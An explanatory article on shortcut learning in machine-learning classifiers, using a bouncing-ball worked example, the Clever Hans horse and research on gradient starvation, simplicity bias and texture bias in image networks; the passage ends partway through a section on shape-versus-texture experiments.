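# Why classifiers that learn patterns give right answers for wrong reasons

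## What does it mean to be right for the wrong reason?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "healthy" for a chest X-ray. Engineers rarely write the rule for doing this themselves, since nobody can spell out which arrangements of pixels make a cat. Instead, they collect examples labeled with the right answers and have a learning program search for a rule that reproduces those answers. The rule it finds may differ from the one they intended. For example, a classifier that has learned "round things bounce" is right about tennis balls and wrong about a ball of putty, but both answers are based on shape rather than on what makes things bounce.

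A classifier is trained on examples, each consisting of an input and a label, which is the correct category. The program starts with a rule that contains adjustable numbers. It computes an answer for every training example, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap. After enough rounds, the rule uses certain features of the input. A feature is any property that a rule can use, such as roundness, colour or a background of grass.

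A classifier could score perfectly on its training examples by memorizing them. To guard against this, engineers set aside a random part of their examples before training and test the finished classifier on that part. Its accuracy is the share of answers it gets right. Because the split is random, the two sets of examples don't differ systematically. Papers call this an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed"; a plainer name is "familiar test". A shifted test (in papers, an out-of-distribution or o.o.d. test) uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training images.

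### A thousand objects

Suppose that someone drops 1,000 objects on a hard floor and records whether each one is round and whether it bounces.

| | Bounces | Does not bounce |
|---|---|---|
| Round | 475 (tennis balls, rubber balls) | 25 (putty balls, snowballs) |
| Not round | 25 (rubber cubes) | 475 (books, bricks) |

Bouncing is common among the round objects (475 of 500) and rare among the others (25 of 500). The rule "round things bounce, other things do not" is therefore right on 475 + 475 = 950 of these 1,000 objects, an accuracy of 95%. Roundness has high predictivity, meaning that it indicates the label reliably. The correlation between being round and bouncing, on a scale from −1 to 1, is (475 × 475 − 25 × 25) / (500 × 500) = 0.9.

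But objects bounce because they are elastic, not because they are round. An object squashes when it hits the floor. An elastic material then springs back and returns most of the energy, while putty stays squashed. Colorado State University's *HAPPY / SAD BALLS* describes two black spheres of the same mass, density and appearance, one of which bounces while the other stays on the floor. The ball that bounces is neoprene. The other is polynorbornene, a rubber that turns most of the energy of the fall into heat, as Texas A&M University's *Happy and sad balls* explains. Because the balls look the same, no rule that works from a photograph could tell them apart.

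Elasticity is therefore the intended feature, the property that the designers want the rule to use. Many papers call it the core feature. Roundness accompanies elasticity in the 1,000 objects because people who want a thing to bounce usually make it round and out of rubber. A spurious correlation is a link like this one, which holds in the training data but not in the conditions that matter, though researchers disagree about how broadly to apply the word "spurious". A shortcut is a rule that relies on such a link, does well on data like the training data and fails when conditions change.

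Conflict cases are inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Here they are the 50 objects that the roundness rule, by construction, gets wrong. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides data into groups by the combination of label and spurious attribute, which here gives the four cells of the table. The roundness rule scores 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy in the cell where it does worst, is therefore 0%, even though its average accuracy is 95%.

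That average depends on the mix of objects as much as on the rule. If a share *c* of the objects are conflict cases (putty balls and rubber cubes), the roundness rule has an accuracy of 1 − *c*. It scores 95% when 5% of the objects are conflict cases, 50% when half are, which is no better than a coin toss, and 0% when all are. The elasticity rule scores 100% on every mix.

A classifier can therefore depend on a shortcut for years without doing harm, as long as the mix of cases stays the same. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) uses a model simple enough to solve exactly to show that a correlation in the training data, a learned rule that uses it, and failure in testing are separate events, each with its own condition. The classifier fails on test data in which the shortcut's correlation with the label has turned negative (−0.30), but not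 in a control in which the correlation stays at 0.70.

A program's reason for an answer is the feature that the answer depends on. We can test whether an answer depends on a feature by changing that feature and leaving the rest alone. For example, suppose a classifier says that a rubber ball bounces. If we mold the same rubber into a cube and the answer changes to "does not bounce", the first answer depended on the ball's roundness.

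Researchers have not agreed on a single formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which measures shortcut bias using comparisons like this one. It takes pairs of inputs that share one feature and differ in the other, and computes how much more often the classifier's answers match within a pair than the true labels do. Under the roundness rule, a rubber ball and a rubber cube have the same label but get different answers, so the score is 0 − 1 = −1. A rubber ball and a putty ball have different labels but get the same answer, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the second score and the first, which is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1 for the roundness rule. For the elasticity rule, both scores are 0, so the bias is also 0.

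### Four kinds of rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) provides the most widely used classification of these possibilities. It starts with all the rules a classifier could implement and narrows the set three times, according to which tests a rule passes. Most rules fail on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on a familiar test because they rely on accidental features of the particular examples, which is usually called overfitting. Shortcuts pass both of these tests but fail on a shifted test, while the intended rule passes all three.

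Each kind has a specimen among the 1,000 objects:

| Rule | The 1,000 training objects | New objects from the same source | New conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything bounces | 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Look the object up in a stored list; if it is missing, guess | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Round things bounce | 95% | about 95% | 0% |
| Elastic things bounce | 100% | 100% | 100% |

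On conflict cases, where roundness and elasticity disagree, the roundness shortcut does worse than the two useless rules above it. A guess is right half the time, but roundness always gives the wrong answer. A classifier that fails this way has learned a real pattern and applies it consistently, so Geirhos and colleagues describe such failures as generalisation in an unintended direction.

People, not the data, determine that the fourth rule is the intended one. For most problems worth automating, they cannot write the intended rule down, which is why they turned to learning from examples.

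Geirhos and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a toy experiment. They made 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a white star and half a white moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. A classifier could sort these images correctly by at least three rules. It could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

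They then trained a plain three-layer neural network in which every pixel of the canvas has its own connections. It classified all the training images correctly and easily handled new images with the same layout. But when they tested it on 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons placed at random across the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%. A rule that uses position alone should score about 50% on such images, because a randomly placed star lands in a "star" quarter half the time. If shape had contributed much to the network's answers, the score would have been noticeably higher.

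A second network, trained on the same images, scored 100% on both sets. It was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the entire image. This one then averaged the filters' responses over all positions, which removed almost all information about where the figure was in the image. The two networks learned different rules from the same data because they had different inductive biases. A learner's inductive bias is everything, other than the data, that leads it to learn one rule that fits the data rather than another.

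The experiment doesn't establish that the convolutional network had learned shape. The scattered stars were still bigger than the scattered moons, so a rule that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%, and a network that averages over the canvas seems well suited to counting them. A shifted test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on, so ruling out pixel counting would require varying the sizes as well. Geirhos and colleagues mention such a test but do not report it for this network.

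### Why a familiar test cannot separate the rules

The position rule and the shape rule agree on every image in which stars and moons stay in their usual quarters. Two rules that give the same answer on every test case get the same score, whatever the labels are. A bigger test doesn't help if its cases come from the same source, because the rules would also agree on a million more images with stars in the top right. The training data don't distinguish the rules either, so, as The Gradient's *Shortcuts* explains, position and shape are both valid solutions to the problem the network was given. People expected the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data required it to.

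Engineers also meet this situation in practical systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. People tend to treat those classifiers as interchangeable, which the paper identifies as a key reason systems behave badly after deployment.

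*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut more strictly, as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and matches it on every training input. In one of the paper's examples, the intended rule must check that two points in a network lie on the same ring, exactly half a ring apart. If every connected pair in the training data meets that condition, a rule that checks only whether the points are connected fits the data just as well.

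By that standard, roundness would not count, because it fails on 50 of the 1,000 objects. On new objects from the same source, the elasticity rule scores 100% and the roundness rule about 95%, so a test on such objects can in principle rank the two correctly. But an engineer who has only the roundness classifier sees a respectable-looking score of 95%, and has to go through the mistakes one at a time to learn that they are all putty balls and rubber cubes.

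Matters get worse if the intended feature is hard to read. Suppose that the classifier works from photographs, and that the best judgement of elasticity from a photograph is right for 90% of the objects. The elasticity rule now scores 90% on the familiar test and the roundness rule 95%. Anyone who picks the classifier with the higher score picks the shortcut. (A rule that combined both features might score higher than either, and would still lean on roundness.)

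This case fits the definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), where a feature is spurious if, during training, it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but carries none during deployment. If a classifier could read elasticity, the core feature, perfectly, roundness would add nothing even in training and so would not be spurious. When several rules fit the training data, which one the classifier learns depends on the features' availability, or how easily the learner can extract them from the input, as well as their predictivity.

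Real data can be as lopsided as the stars and moons. Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of news articles in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* Fake-news detectors routinely score above 0.98 out of 1 on this collection. Its 21,417 genuine articles all come from one news agency, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The two groups also share no topic labels, and a classifier given only the topic label achieved a perfect score.

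Verma then removed the labels, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles. The score of a simple classifier that weighs individual words and word pairs fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the agency's house style appears in everything it publishes. For the shifted test, he tested classifiers trained on this collection on LIAR, a separate set of short political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They ranked false claims above true ones 54 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

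This is a preprint by a single researcher. Part of the drop may also have little to do with shortcuts, because a one-sentence claim differs from a news article in length and genre as well as in origin. The same caution isn't needed for the perfect score from topic labels alone, which shows that a program can classify this collection without error and without any information about whether a story is true.

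### Clever Hans

Psychologists met this problem long before neural networks existed. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse named Hans seemed able to add, read and tell the date, answering by tapping a hoof. His owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission and believed the horse's abilities were real. In September 1904, a commission that included a zoo director and a circus manager correctly concluded that no trickery was involved.

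Hans had passed many familiar tests, and new questions and new questioners made little difference, but in nearly all of these trials the questioner knew the answer. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he removed that condition. He held up numbered cards so that nobody present could see the number, and alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that no one could blame a failure on the horse being tired or out of sorts. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear without knowing the other's. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 when the two men repeated the sums knowing the answers.

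So the answers depended on something the questioner supplied. When Pfungst put large blinders on the horse, Hans answered 89% of the questions correctly with the questioner in view and 6% (2 out of 35) with the questioner out of sight. After watching for a long time, Pfungst found the cue. Questioners bent forward slightly to look at the hoof after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without meaning to, and he stopped. In one series of trials in which nobody knew the number, he always tapped too many times (14 for 8, 17 for 10 and 9 for 3), as one would expect if the signal to stop came late.

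Until then, Pfungst had only removed the cue. Hans's failures showed that he needed it, unless he failed because the blinders upset him. Pfungst addressed this possibility with trials in which Hans wore the blinders but could still see the questioner. Finally, he created conflict cases, in which the cue and the arithmetic gave different answers. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Pfungst ran twenty-six such trials, with similar results.

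## Why does training settle on the shortcut?

The two networks trained on stars and moons learned different rules because their inductive biases differed. A classifier with only two adjustable numbers can learn to classify the 1,000 objects, so we can see how such a bias works by following those two numbers throughout training.

Each object gets three numbers. The label *y* is +1 if the object bounces and −1 if it does not. Roundness *r* is +1 for round objects and −1 for the rest. Elasticity *e* comes from an instrument that responds only weakly, so it reads +0.2 for elastic objects and −0.2 for the rest. The sign of *e* always matches the label, while *r* is five times as large in magnitude but has the wrong sign for 50 objects.

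The classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the score *w*ᵣ × *r* + *w*ₑ × *e*. It predicts "bounces" if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, called the loss. The usual choice for two categories is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−*m*)), where *m*, the example's margin, is the label times the score. The margin is positive when the answer is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the average loss rises or falls as each weight changes, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats.

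### The first step

For the logistic loss, each example pushes each weight by *y* × feature × 1/(1 + exp(*m*)). The last factor is close to 1 for an example the classifier gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it gets right by a wide margin. At the start every score is zero, so the factor is one half for all 1,000 examples, and the push on each weight is half the average of *y* × feature.

For roundness, *y* × *r* is +1 for 950 objects and −1 for 50, so the average is 0.9 and the push is 0.45. For elasticity, *y* × *e* is 0.2 for every object, so the push is 0.10. With a step size of 1, these pushes become the new weights.

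The gap between roundness and elasticity widens when the classifier applies the weights. Roundness contributes 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 to the size of a score, while elasticity contributes only 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02. The weak elasticity signal reduces this contribution twice, first by keeping the learned weight small and then by being multiplied by that weight. A putty ball, which is round but not elastic, scores 0.45 − 0.02 = 0.43, so the classifier predicts that it will bounce.

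If someone scaled the instrument's readings up to +1 and −1, elasticity would contribute 0.50 after the first step, more than roundness, even though the objects and their labels hadn't changed.

### What longer training changes

The first step is not the last word. If training continues on all 1,000 objects with the same step size, the contributions develop like this:

| Steps | Roundness | Elasticity | Score of a putty ball |
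|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | +0.43 (bounces) |
| about 60 | 2.7 | 0.3 | +2.4 (bounces) |
| about 600 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 (undecided) |
| about 140 million | 1.5 | 14.7 | −13.2 (does not bounce) |

By step 60 the classifier has become much worse on putty balls, and its score, read as a probability, gives them a 91% chance of bouncing. But the roundness weight has stopped growing. The 950 ordinary objects now have large margins, so each contributes little to the gradient, while each of the 50 conflict cases contributes a lot, and the two groups' effects on the roundness weight cancel out. (With the instrument unplugged, the roundness weight would settle at log(950/50) = 2.94.) Both groups still increase the elasticity weight, though by only about 0.018 per step instead of the original 0.10. Around step 600 the elasticity weight overtakes the roundness weight and the classifier gets all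 1,000 objects right.

A general result underlies the last row. Data are linearly separable if some linear rule classifies every example correctly, as elasticity does here. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on such data, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the maximum-margin rule. Among rules whose weights have the same overall size, this rule gives its worst-scoring example the largest margin.

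Among the 1,000 objects, an ordinary object has a margin of 0.2*w*ₑ + *w*ᵣ and a conflict case has a margin of 0.2*w*ₑ − *w*ᵣ. Any weight on roundness, positive or negative, lowers one of the two. The smaller margin is therefore largest when *w*ᵣ is zero, so the maximum-margin rule gives roundness no weight.

Gradient descent approaches it very slowly. With a fixed step size, the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/log(*t*) after *t* steps, as Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) also proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They found that increasing the step size aggressively speeds this up in linear models with a closely related loss. In the example, the weight on roundness settles near 1.5 while the weight on elasticity grows without limit, and it takes about 140 million steps before elasticity counts ten times as much as roundness.

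If we remove the 50 conflict cases and train on the other 950, every object is either (1, 0.2) with the label +1 or (−1, −0.2) with the label −1. Every push therefore points in the direction (1, 0.2), and the two weights keep the ratio 5 to 1 throughout training. This ratio also gives the maximum-margin rule for these data. With weights of 1 and 0.2, a rubber ball scores 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 and a putty ball scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, so the classifier predicts that both will bounce, with almost the same confidence, however long it trains.

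Both results occur because a maximum-margin rule depends on its worst case, however rare that case is. Using roundness makes the worst case worse when roundness is misleading for 50 objects, but it enlarges every margin when roundness is misleading for none. In the second case, the rule therefore doesn't rely on a faint instrument alone.

In practice, engineers stop training long before step 140 million, and they often add a penalty that keeps the weights small. Both habits make the classifier more likely to rely on the shortcut. If the overall size of the weights cannot exceed 1, putting all the weight on roundness gives an average loss of 0.36, while putting it all on elasticity gives 0.60, even with the conflict cases included.

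### Loud features and reliable ones

The faint instrument lacks availability. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied availability and predictivity separately to see how they trade off. They generated artificial examples from two hidden quantities, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time or less. They spread both over 100 input numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant, much like turning up the instrument.

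Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on it than that classifier did. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the louder one. With enough amplification, they did so even when the louder feature was less reliable. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

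They also derived a formula for the trade-off using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats training a very wide network as a simpler, solvable problem. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the feature with the larger product of amplification and predictivity has more influence. Predictivity here is the distance between the two classes' averages divided by the spread within a class. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has more influence than a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is amplified about 1.24 times as much. The derivation needs further approximations, including a very small spread within each class, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

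An image classifier can favour a feature because it covers many pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to classify the images. The network tended to rely on the larger figure's colour even when it was the less reliable clue. They found a similar pattern in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The more reliably the background indicated the kind of bird, the worse the network did on birds against the wrong background, and its accuracy fell much more steeply than a statistically optimal classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on these mismatched images.

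One of their findings seems to contradict the worked example. They proved that linear networks have no bias towards available features, and their linear models showed little of it in experiments. Yet the bouncing classifier is linear and relies on roundness immediately. The data probably explain the difference. Their two features were both noisy, so no linear rule classified everything correctly and a single rule minimized the loss. Amplifying a feature tenfold therefore only makes its final weight ten times smaller. But infinitely many rules perfectly fit the 950 objects without conflict cases, and the scale of the features determines which of these rules training approaches.

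### Simple features and complex ones

A feature can also be hard to use because the boundary between the categories is complicated. Suppose a classifier has to tell white swans from bears. A single cut on colour separates them, except for polar bears. Shape separates them almost perfectly but requires a more intricate rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give this example in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough if low values mean one category and high values the other. If the categories alternate across five stretches of values, the boundary needs four pieces.

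In one dataset Shah and colleagues used, every example had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify perfectly. To find out which features the trained networks used, they shuffled the simple feature among the examples so that it no longer predicted the label. The networks' performance fell to chance, but it stayed perfect when the 49 complex features were shuffled instead. They got the same result with images that showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, with a zero above every car and a one above every truck. The networks' answers depended only on the digit.

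They then made the simple feature unreliable, so that no linear rule based on it could exceed 95% accuracy, the same limit as for roundness. The networks kept relying on it, even though the complex features still predicted the label perfectly. A preference for simple rules is usually considered good in machine learning, since it helps explain why large networks do not just memorize their training examples. In this experiment, it lowered accuracy even on test data similar to the training data.

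These datasets have to be artificial because nobody has a general definition of a "feature" in a natural photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

Another explanation for the preference comes from counting the weight settings that implement each rule. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* describes experiments in which several cues indicated the label equally well. Networks still favoured some cues, such as colour in pictures of simple shapes and ethnicity in photographs of faces. Far more weight settings implement the favoured rules than the others, which the paper attributes to the favoured rules having shorter descriptions. On this view, a network ends up with a simple rule partly because training is more likely to land on a rule that many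 weight settings implement.

### When the easy feature uses up the error

The slow growth of the elasticity weight after step 60 is a case of gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. An example changes the weights only while there is error left to correct on it. Once the classifier has used roundness to remove nearly all the error on 950 objects, those objects contribute almost nothing to the learning of elasticity, although elasticity would classify them correctly too.

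*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A small network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between the crescents, using both the horizontal and vertical position of each point. The researchers then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now separated them by horizontal position alone, with a boundary that ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting restored the curve.

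The paper also proves a version of this for two features. Making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof uses the same wide-network approximation as Hermann and colleagues, and assumes that the two features are only slightly entangled in the examples. It also includes a penalty on large weights, so the result describes the end point of training rather than a temporary delay.

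Starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant feature is just as reliable after deployment, leaving weak features unlearned can prevent overfitting, as the paper points out. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, for models that predict numbers, between relying less on a spurious feature and having low error on familiar data.

### Memorizing the exceptions

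In the worked example, the 50 conflict cases eventually corrected the classifier. Real inputs contain thousands of numbers rather than two, so a classifier can instead keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a dataset much like the bouncing one. It had a stable feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut that was ten times as large and right 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the stable feature would have scored 100% on both sets. Theirs got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, and its test accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training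 data. It was about 90% accurate on new examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% accurate on those where the shortcut was wrong.

The explanation is again the maximum-margin rule, which is equivalently the rule with the smallest weights that achieves a margin of at least 1 on every example. A loud feature needs only a small weight to reach that margin. In the bouncing example, roundness would need a weight of 1 and elasticity a weight of 5. Roundness alone misclassifies the exceptions, but small weights on the noise can correct them.

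Suppose we multiply each exception's noise values by its label, add up the results across all the exceptions, and use a small multiple of that sum as the weights on the noise columns. When the classifier scores one of these exceptions, its noise values are multiplied by themselves, because they are part of the sum, and this gives a total that grows in proportion to the number of columns. Any other example's noise is unrelated to the sum, so positive and negative products largely cancel, and what remains grows only as the square root of the number of columns. With enough columns, the weights correct every exception while barely changing the other examples' scores. They don't help with new exceptions, because the noise in those is different.

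Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin rule does this, and depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, if the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training data, there are enough noise columns, and the shortcut's values are large enough.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) gives a way to predict whether exceptions will help. It sets the shortcut aside and compares the smallest weights that separate the exceptions with the smallest that separate the whole dataset. If the exceptions need much smaller weights, the maximum-margin rule must keep a substantial weight on the shortcut. If the two are about the same size, the weight on the shortcut must be small. When roundness and elasticity are the only features, the 50 conflict cases and the full set of 1,000 objects both need an elasticity weight of 5, so roundness drops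 out. Adding columns of noise makes it possible to separate the 50 with smaller weights than the 1,000 need.

Larger networks have more capacity for this kind of memorizing. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that when networks were already much larger than they needed to be to fit all their training examples, making them bigger could reduce the average error on new data yet increase the error on minority groups, such as putty balls. They trace this to a bias towards rules that leave few examples to memorize. In the earlier example, where the classifier can judge elasticity from photographs correctly for only 90% of the objects, the elasticity rule leaves 100 objects to memorize and the roundness rule leaves 50, so this bias favors the roundness shortcut.

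### Where the explanations compete

These accounts overlap, but some of their predictions differ. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes early training but does not explain why a more reliable feature fails to take over later. It also cannot explain their experiment, in which the shortcut and the stable feature are both linear, and so equally simple, but the shortcut has larger values.

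Shah and colleagues object to explanations based on margins because, in their datasets, a boundary that used simple and complex features together would have had a much larger margin than the one the networks learned. If training always maximized the distance between the boundary and the examples, it should have found that boundary. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers only linear rules and a restricted case of deeper networks, so neither result refutes the other. Margins explain the choice between two linear features well, but the experiments favour simplicity as the explanation for why networks choose a straight boundary over a crooked one.

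The researchers split along different lines over memorization. Sagawa and colleagues connect the problem to oversized models, but the classifier in the experiment by Puli and colleagues still learned the shortcut with 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Excess size can evidently make reliance on a shortcut worse, but it isn't necessary for it. Puli and colleagues also note that the shortcut in the linear theory of Sagawa and colleagues carries information that the core feature lacks, so even an ideal learner would use it. The shortcut in the dataset Puli and colleagues used carries no such extra information.

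A remedy's success does not show which explanation is correct either. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on large scores to stop a strong feature from crowding out a weak one. Puli and colleagues found that the same penalty works on their dataset, even though an assumption behind the original theory fails there. They attribute its success to more even margins. A rule that gives ordinary objects and conflict cases the same margin cannot put any weight on roundness, because roundness raises the margin on ordinary objects and lowers it on conflict cases.

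### A proof for a harder signal

A staircase light can be wired to two switches so that it is on when exactly one of them is up, a relation logicians call exclusive or (XOR). The position of one switch alone doesn't help predict whether the light is on. If the light is also usually on when it is dark outside and off when it is not, a classifier can learn to predict it from how the switches work or from the darkness.

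LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed this problem mathematically. Each of their examples has *d* inputs, all +1 or −1. Two of them determine the label by XOR, a third (the shortcut) agrees with the label except in a small share λ of cases, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and gradient descent adjusts both layers. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the network has no fixed set of exceptions to memorize. The mechanism of Puli and colleagues therefore does not explain why this network learns the shortcut.

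At the first step of training, a linear classifier would get no push towards either switch, because the label times either switch averages to zero. The push towards the shortcut is half of 1 − 2λ, which is 0.45 if 5% of the cases are exceptions, the same as for roundness. A network with a hidden layer can learn XOR because its random starting weights happen to combine the two switches slightly, but this effect shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

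LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases. In a very short first phase, the signs of the weights in the two layers line up so that every hidden unit passes the shortcut on in the right direction. The shortcut's weights then grow exponentially and soon determine nearly every answer. In the last and longest phase, the ordinary examples have large margins, so their effect on the weights fades. The shortcut's growth slows, but XOR learning slows far more, because the factor that multiplies it shrinks exponentially as the margins grow. This is gradient starvation, shown without simplifying the network into a linear one.

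According to the theorem, after about as much training as would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions as *d* increases.

The result holds only if exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log(*d*). A fixed 5% does not meet this condition. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with fixed shares and 100 inputs, the network eventually learned XOR when exceptions were common enough. Some hidden units came to respond to the switches, while others continued to respond to the shortcut.

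They also solved a simplified version with a single hidden unit. In it, the margin due to the shortcut settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. For 5% exceptions this is 2.94, the same level at which roundness would have stopped if the instrument had been unplugged. After that, the response to XOR grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) times that level, which is 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%. So, at least in this idealized case, rare exceptions delay the learning of the intended rule but don't prevent it. There is not yet a full proof for fixed shares of exceptions.

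### Where a network keeps its shortcut

If some units of a network can carry the intended feature while others carry the shortcut, the network may still have the intended feature when it answers wrongly, but give it too little weight.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined this by dividing image classifiers into six consecutive blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean images and others on images with a shortcut, then measured the combined network's errors on clean images. Most of their results are for networks that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One shortcut was a faint handwritten digit in the corner of a small photograph, which nearly always indicated the category. In its stronger form, this shortcut raised the error rate of VGG-11, an older convolutional network,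 from 7.2% to 52.4%, and that of ConvNeXt-T, a modern one, from 1.9% to 11.6%.

No single block accounted for the whole increase. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that the earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut and the later ones mostly "forget" the core features. But which layers encode the shortcut depends on what the shortcut is. In DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the digit. When the shortcut was a link between gender and hair colour in celebrity photographs, the fifth block accounted for about 60% of the encoding in all four networks they tested.

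"Forgetting" may also be too strong a word. When the shortcut was nearly perfect, training just the final layer on clean images, on top of five blocks trained with the shortcut, removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors. The final layer only weighs the features that the earlier blocks compute, so those blocks must still have been producing much of what the network needed to answer correctly.

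This result is milder than that of Shah and colleagues, who found that shuffling the complex features made no difference at all. The two findings are compatible because shuffling tests which features the answers depend on, and a network can compute a feature that its answers do not use. Earlier training on ImageNet may also have helped by supplying features of birds and faces before the shortcut appeared. The dataset and the type of network together explained more than 80% of the variation in where the shortcut entered, so Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend tailoring any layer-by-layer repair to the network and data.

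## Do image classifiers go by shape, by texture or by something else?

A photograph of a cat contains several features that a network could use to label it. The cat's global shape is how its parts are arranged, with the head at one end of the body and the tail at the other. Its local shape is the form of small parts and edges, such as a pointed ear. Its texture is a fine, repeated surface pattern, in this case fur. In ordinary photographs all three features indicate "cat", so testing a network on such photographs cannot show which features its answer depends on.

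*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) recounts researchers' long-held assumption that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape, but some findings conflict with it. On the usual account, the early layers respond to edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise a car from its parts. Yet networks did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture, and still recognised pictures that kept an object's textures but not its layout. BagNets, a family of networks that can use only small windows of an image and cannot relate distant windows to each other, also did surprisingly well on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right category among its top five answers for 70.0% of the images, compared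 with 92.9% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues removed the texture from photographs by turning them into black silhouettes and line drawings, and networks did much worse on these than people did. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing because nothing in its training looked like one. So they also made conflict cases, which look more like natural images but combine the shape of one category with the texture of another.

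The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. For a bottle, it was a picture filled with bottles. The researchers replaced any source image that one of the study's four networks misclassified, so that a wrong answer on a mixed image could not be due to a source image the network couldn't recognise on its own.

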